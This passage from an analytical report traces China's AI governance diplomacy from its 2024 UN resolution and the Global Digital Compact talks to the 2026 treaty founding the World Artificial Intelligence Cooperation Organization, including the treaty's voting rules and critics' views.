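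The Chinese resolution has more on practical help than the American one. The Assembly encouraged joint laboratories, training centres, courses and more finance, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the problems developing countries face. But all of this was voluntary, and no country promised an amount. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, and fairly described the American one as "more general" and his own as about capacity building. An American spokesperson said the Chinese text had come out of negotiations meant to advance the approach Washington set out in March.

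Li (2024), a Chinese reporter, wrote in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* that the resolution embodied the "core principles" of the Initiative. The resolution does include equal opportunities and help for poorer countries, but it does not mention sovereignty, which is also one of the Initiative's principles.

### What China wanted from the Global Digital Compact

The same arguments came up in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, which covered all of digital policy. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations in 2024. China had set out its position in its May 2023 paper, and Lynch found much of that position repeated in a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments.

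As in that paper, China wanted the Compact to call development the "primary and basic human right" and to warn against "politicizing human rights issues". It also proposed that governments "urgently eliminate and prevent" the spread of information that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, separatism or extremism. Lynch points out that China had used similar language to justify abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in its far west. Another amendment described the abuse of "unilateral coercive measures" as a systemic violation of human rights.

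China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria asked to delete a plan for a UN service that would advise governments on human rights and technology. Democracies were divided on the proposal. Japan, an American ally that doubted the need for new AI institutions, also wanted the service removed, while the United States was open to it.

China also wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The Biden administration doubted the value of new UN bodies and wanted to protect technology companies' intellectual property. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, said China was telling poorer countries that the West wanted to preserve American dominance while China wanted to share. Fernando Marani of New York University called the Chinese proposals on technology sharing "music to the ears of the global south". But the competing resolutions irritated many delegations,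 because the two powers seemed to be settling questions that all 193 UN members were still negotiating.

### From the drafts to the final text

In May 2024 the negotiators circulated a revised draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* without many of China's amendments. The first version had already based governments' cooperation on international law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

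On 11 July the negotiators tried to finalise a draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), through a "silence procedure", under which a text is agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. The draft described the participation of "all states and other stakeholders" as the "cornerstone" of the Compact. The attempt failed on 16 July. According to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the European Union and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, were among those that objected.

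In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil society groups raised their own concerns about human rights and protested that the July draft, unlike the earlier ones, was not public. Governments were finishing the text largely among themselves, including those that praised multistakeholder rule-making.

World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. On AI, they recognised the UN's "important role" in governance and promised to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue, but they did not create an institution to govern AI. They supported wider access to open models, data and computing power for developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding.

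Governments promised to uphold international human rights law throughout the life of digital technologies and not to shut down the internet. They listed the right to development among human rights but did not rank it above the others. The UN human rights office kept a role in advising governments on technology, but only on request and within existing or voluntary funding. The final text left out China's description of sanctions as a human rights violation and its warning against politicising rights.

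China also failed to give governments more control over internet governance. The Compact confirms that internet governance should remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", with companies, engineers and civil society fully involved. Governments also agreed that other stakeholders should take part in the dialogue on AI.

China had more success on the role of the UN. The panel and the dialogue went ahead despite American doubts about new UN bodies, and every country can take part in the dialogue, as China had wanted. Xu Peixi (2026), in *The Dual Tracks of International AI Governance Debates under the UN Framework*, argues that the Compact gave the UN legitimacy in governing civilian AI, and that many Chinese positions are "inextricably linked" to such texts. That is reasonable, but it does not show that China caused the result. Secretary-General António Guterres had been promoting a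 UN role in AI before China announced the Initiative, and many other governments wanted one.

### Chinese ideas and older demands

Developing countries had demanded finance, technology transfer and a fairer say in international rules for decades, so China can easily be given too much credit for language on helping them. The American AI resolution of March 2024 and the Chinese one of July both cite the 2015 Addis Ababa agreement on paying for development. Both also include the phrase "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", so its inclusion did not depend on the Initiative. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from a research organisation of developing countries, describes financing as a key subject throughout the talks.

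These countries also had their own spokespeople. Uganda presented the position of the Group of 77 and China in the first 2024 round, according to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024). Argentina supported that position and also argued for better connectivity and digital identity systems. China often negotiates alongside the group, so an outsider cannot easily tell which of them first made a given request.

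The closest parallels to the Initiative are the clause requiring foreign suppliers to respect sovereignty and local law, the opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" in AI, and the strong support for open-source models. These were not only Chinese concerns, since many poorer countries resent American sanctions. Governments dropped or weakened all three in the capacity-building resolution. China succeeded most where its aims matched what many developing countries already wanted.

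China accepted the outcome and kept citing it. In September 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a speech promising "concrete steps" to implement both the Compact and the capacity-building resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which governments had agreed a month earlier, set out how the panel and dialogue would work.

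## From training programmes to the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2024 to 2026

### Training and a group of friends

In September 2024, a few days after world leaders adopted the Compact, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York. In the Initiative, China had said only that developing countries should get help. The new plan listed kinds of help, including training, digital infrastructure and work on data and safety, but it did not create an organisation.

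China and Zambia also set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Groups of friends are informal groups of states that promote a subject at the UN but cannot make decisions for other members. According to Basu's Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), the group includes eighty countries and UN entities and holds seminars and other events.

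Basu also credits the group with introducing China's 2024 resolution on capacity building, but the General Assembly adopted that resolution in July 2024, before the group first met in December. Basu says the resolution connects AI with national sovereignty, but governments removed the sovereignty clause before adopting it. Both errors make China's diplomacy look more successful than it was.

### From the 2025 action plan to a treaty

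On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Basu found the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". The conference issued China's Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's opening lines, published in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describe AI as a possible "international public good", the term that China's government had used in 2023 for the Belt and Road. Its thirteen points cover subjects such as safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. While proposing a separate organisation, China also endorsed the UN in the plan, calling it the "main channel" for governing AI and citing the Global Digital Compact.

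Five weeks later, at a summit in Tianjin, Xi announced a Global Governance Initiative, the fourth in the series that began with the Global Development Initiative. It covers international institutions in general, and its principles are sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. Chinese officials now present the AI organisation as a way of carrying out the Global Governance Initiative. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, did so in July 2026, in remarks carried by the online brokerage Webull. In the same answer, he said that China had been implementing the 2023 AI Initiative. The organisation cannot have originated in the Global Governance Initiative, though, because Li had proposed it before Xi's announcement.

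Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The agreement is a treaty, unlike the Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and the Compact. It includes the Belt and Road's motto.

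According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a think tank in Bratislava, loosely describes the original 29 as countries "in the Global South", although they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

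Signing the treaty does not by itself make a country a party to it. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it first, on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua. On 18 November, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. Russia's foreign ministry still had to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so with these two publicly reported approvals it still needs one more.

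### What the agreement says

The fullest account of the terms comes from Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI, so it will not deal with the weapons that were the subject of China's first position paper. Its functions are to:

- run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members;
- help members build AI capacity;
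- coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source AI;
- promote global governance of AI and "convergence" with the UN's work on it;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Several of these, including open source and help for poorer countries, come directly from the Initiative. The supply-and-demand platform is new. It could help a health ministry in Togo find a diagnostic system it can afford, but it could also become a sales channel for Chinese companies, since few other members have much AI to supply.

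WAICO has two organs, a Secretariat and a decision-making Council that meets in plenary every year. The Council elects a chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. At least two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if they cannot, a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The table shows how many votes that would take if each member has one vote.

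| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras puts the second figure for 29 members at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just under two-thirds. He also warns that an organisation with three members could take decisions with a single vote in favour. That could happen only if the other member present abstained and the Council followed the usual UN practice of not counting abstentions as votes. His broader worry is sound, because WAICO can start work with three members, and two governments could run an organisation meant to be global if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

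The rule gives China no veto. If all 38 countries joined and voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. In a three-member WAICO, the other two could outvote it. In practice, members will rarely want to outvote the country that hosts the organisation and supplies much of the technology. The consensus rule also allows most disagreements to be settled without a vote. With 38 members, a poorly attended meeting could adopt a decision with 18 votes, fewer than half the membership.

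Each member's annual contribution will depend on its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may adjust contributions for a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. These terms do not appear to stop a Chinese AI company from funding a platform that recommends its products. Whether one could do so will depend largely on financial rules that the Council has yet to write. A member can leave with a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

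### WAICO and the United Nations

China supported UN talks on an AI institution in 2023, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out. When a reporter asked Lin how WAICO would relate to the UN's own AI bodies, he replied that China had always wanted AI governance "within the framework of the United Nations" and listed China's contributions there, but he did not describe any formal link.

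In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two new AI bodies that had been promised in the Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every government, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. It first met in July 2026, the month WAICO's founders signed. Like WAICO, both bodies deal only with civilian AI. They have a wider membership than WAICO but cannot make binding rules.

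Magliveras suggests that WAICO could fill that gap. If its members agreed on binding principles, the UN might have to invite WAICO to the Dialogue, and WAICO's work could shape a treaty drafted by the scientific panel. An invitation is plausible, since WAICO's members can already speak in the Dialogue and could arrive with an agreed position. The panel is unlikely to draft a treaty, because its task is to assess evidence and governments would have to give it a new mandate first.

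UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The two statements are compatible in principle, because any state may apply to join WAICO. But Xinhua quotes only two words of the first statement, which describes WAICO's origins. It does not make WAICO part of the UN or commit UN members to working with it.

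In 2023 Guterres mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for AI. Like WAICO, the agency is legally independent of the UN, but it reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. WAICO could in time negotiate a similar arrangement. The larger difference is in their work. The agency helps poorer countries to use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and its inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. WAICO's listed functions resemble the agency's help to poorer countries but include no inspections.

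### The United States since 2025

The Biden administration had doubted the value of new UN bodies on AI but negotiated over them, whereas the Trump administration has been openly hostile to them. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America's priority was to win the AI race and treated concern about safety as an obstacle. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the administration promised to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". At the Security Council that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

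Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the American alternative at the New Delhi summit in February 2026: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The "stack" is the set of products that AI needs, from chips to models. Basu argues that the American plan has no diplomatic agenda beyond opposing China. This seems a little unfair, since selling American technology to the world is an agenda, and in some ways it resembles China's. But the American plan gives poor countries little say over the rules.

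The United States has also cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy. At the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. China's offer has become more attractive partly because the United States now offers less.

### Why governments joined

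Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was China's answer to "the call of the Global South". He said countries should not create "new historical injustice in AI" and that development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of "a solo performance by a single country". *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reports that he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". China had made this complaint about American technology controls since 2021.

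Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. In November, Vladimir Pertsov, a senior official in the Belarusian president's administration, gave more practical reasons for joining. He wanted members to exchange technology, methods and legal practices, and hoped to use Chinese-backed centres to train staff and develop standards, according to BelTA's *Pertsov* (2026). Belarus is a close partner of China and would probably have joined anyway, but a government with few AI companies of its own could want the same things without caring much about Chinese ideas of sovereignty.

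Cheap models make the offer more attractive. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that cost and access matter more in much of the Global South than small differences in benchmark scores. She says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best Western systems at a fraction of their list prices. Chinese state media claim more than 10 billion downloads of the country's open models. The models are clearly popular, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer or automated system can fetch the same model many times.

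García Herrero sees a commercial weakness in this strategy. A company cannot charge much for a model that others may run for themselves, and fierce competition at home cuts Chinese developers' profits further. If they start to keep their best models closed, WAICO's members would lose one of the main benefits of siding with China. Using an open model also requires no treaty, so a ministry in a country outside WAICO can download one just as easily.

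### Spreading rules or packaging projects

Critics disagree about how much WAICO will affect the rules for AI. Basu, writing two months before the signing, expected China to use the organization to build agreement among friendly governments and then take the result to the UN. In this view, China wants global AI rules to reflect state control over information, and its technology exports and diplomacy support each other. For example, a Chinese model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it. If the model's weights are open, a foreign developer could retrain it to remove that bias, although many users would lack the money or inclination to do so.

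Basu's own history of internet policy suggests limits to China's influence. For years China exported equipment, such as 5G networks and face recognition, more successfully than ideas. Internet shutdowns and website blocking spread even to democracies such as India and Indonesia, but mainly for domestic political reasons. After a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, most developing countries still had not adopted the two countries' full programme. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed AI institutions either. The signatures since then have made that remark out of date, but they do not show that Brazil or Kenya now shares China's view of free speech.

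Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, is more worried. In the CEIAS collection he describes WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. He argues that it can matter without replacing the UN, because a body that trains officials, sets standards and brings governments together can gradually change what those governments regard as normal practice. They can then promote the same practice elsewhere. He sees Serbia's membership as a warning to Europe, but calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

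Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests that WAICO may be mainly "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, rather than a rule-making body. China would gain more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and openings for its technology, which might itself spread norms. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging better testing, though none of its listed functions requires it.

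The record so far fits Blablová's account best. China has formed some AI partnerships without needing WAICO. Basu reports that a China-BRICS AI centre opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and China has an AI cooperation centre with Laos. In September 2026 Belarus's academy of sciences agreed to set up a joint AI laboratory with China's Jilin University.

Xi's new promises at Shanghai were also China's own, and he did not make them conditional on joining:

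- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years;
- AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

Unlike the Initiative, the training pledge has a number and a deadline. It is still modest, since sharing the places equally among the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77 would give each about eight a year. In December 2026 the pledge was only a few months old, too early to judge whether China would keep it. The weather system is probably the easiest promise to check, because the test is whether a country receives usable warnings.
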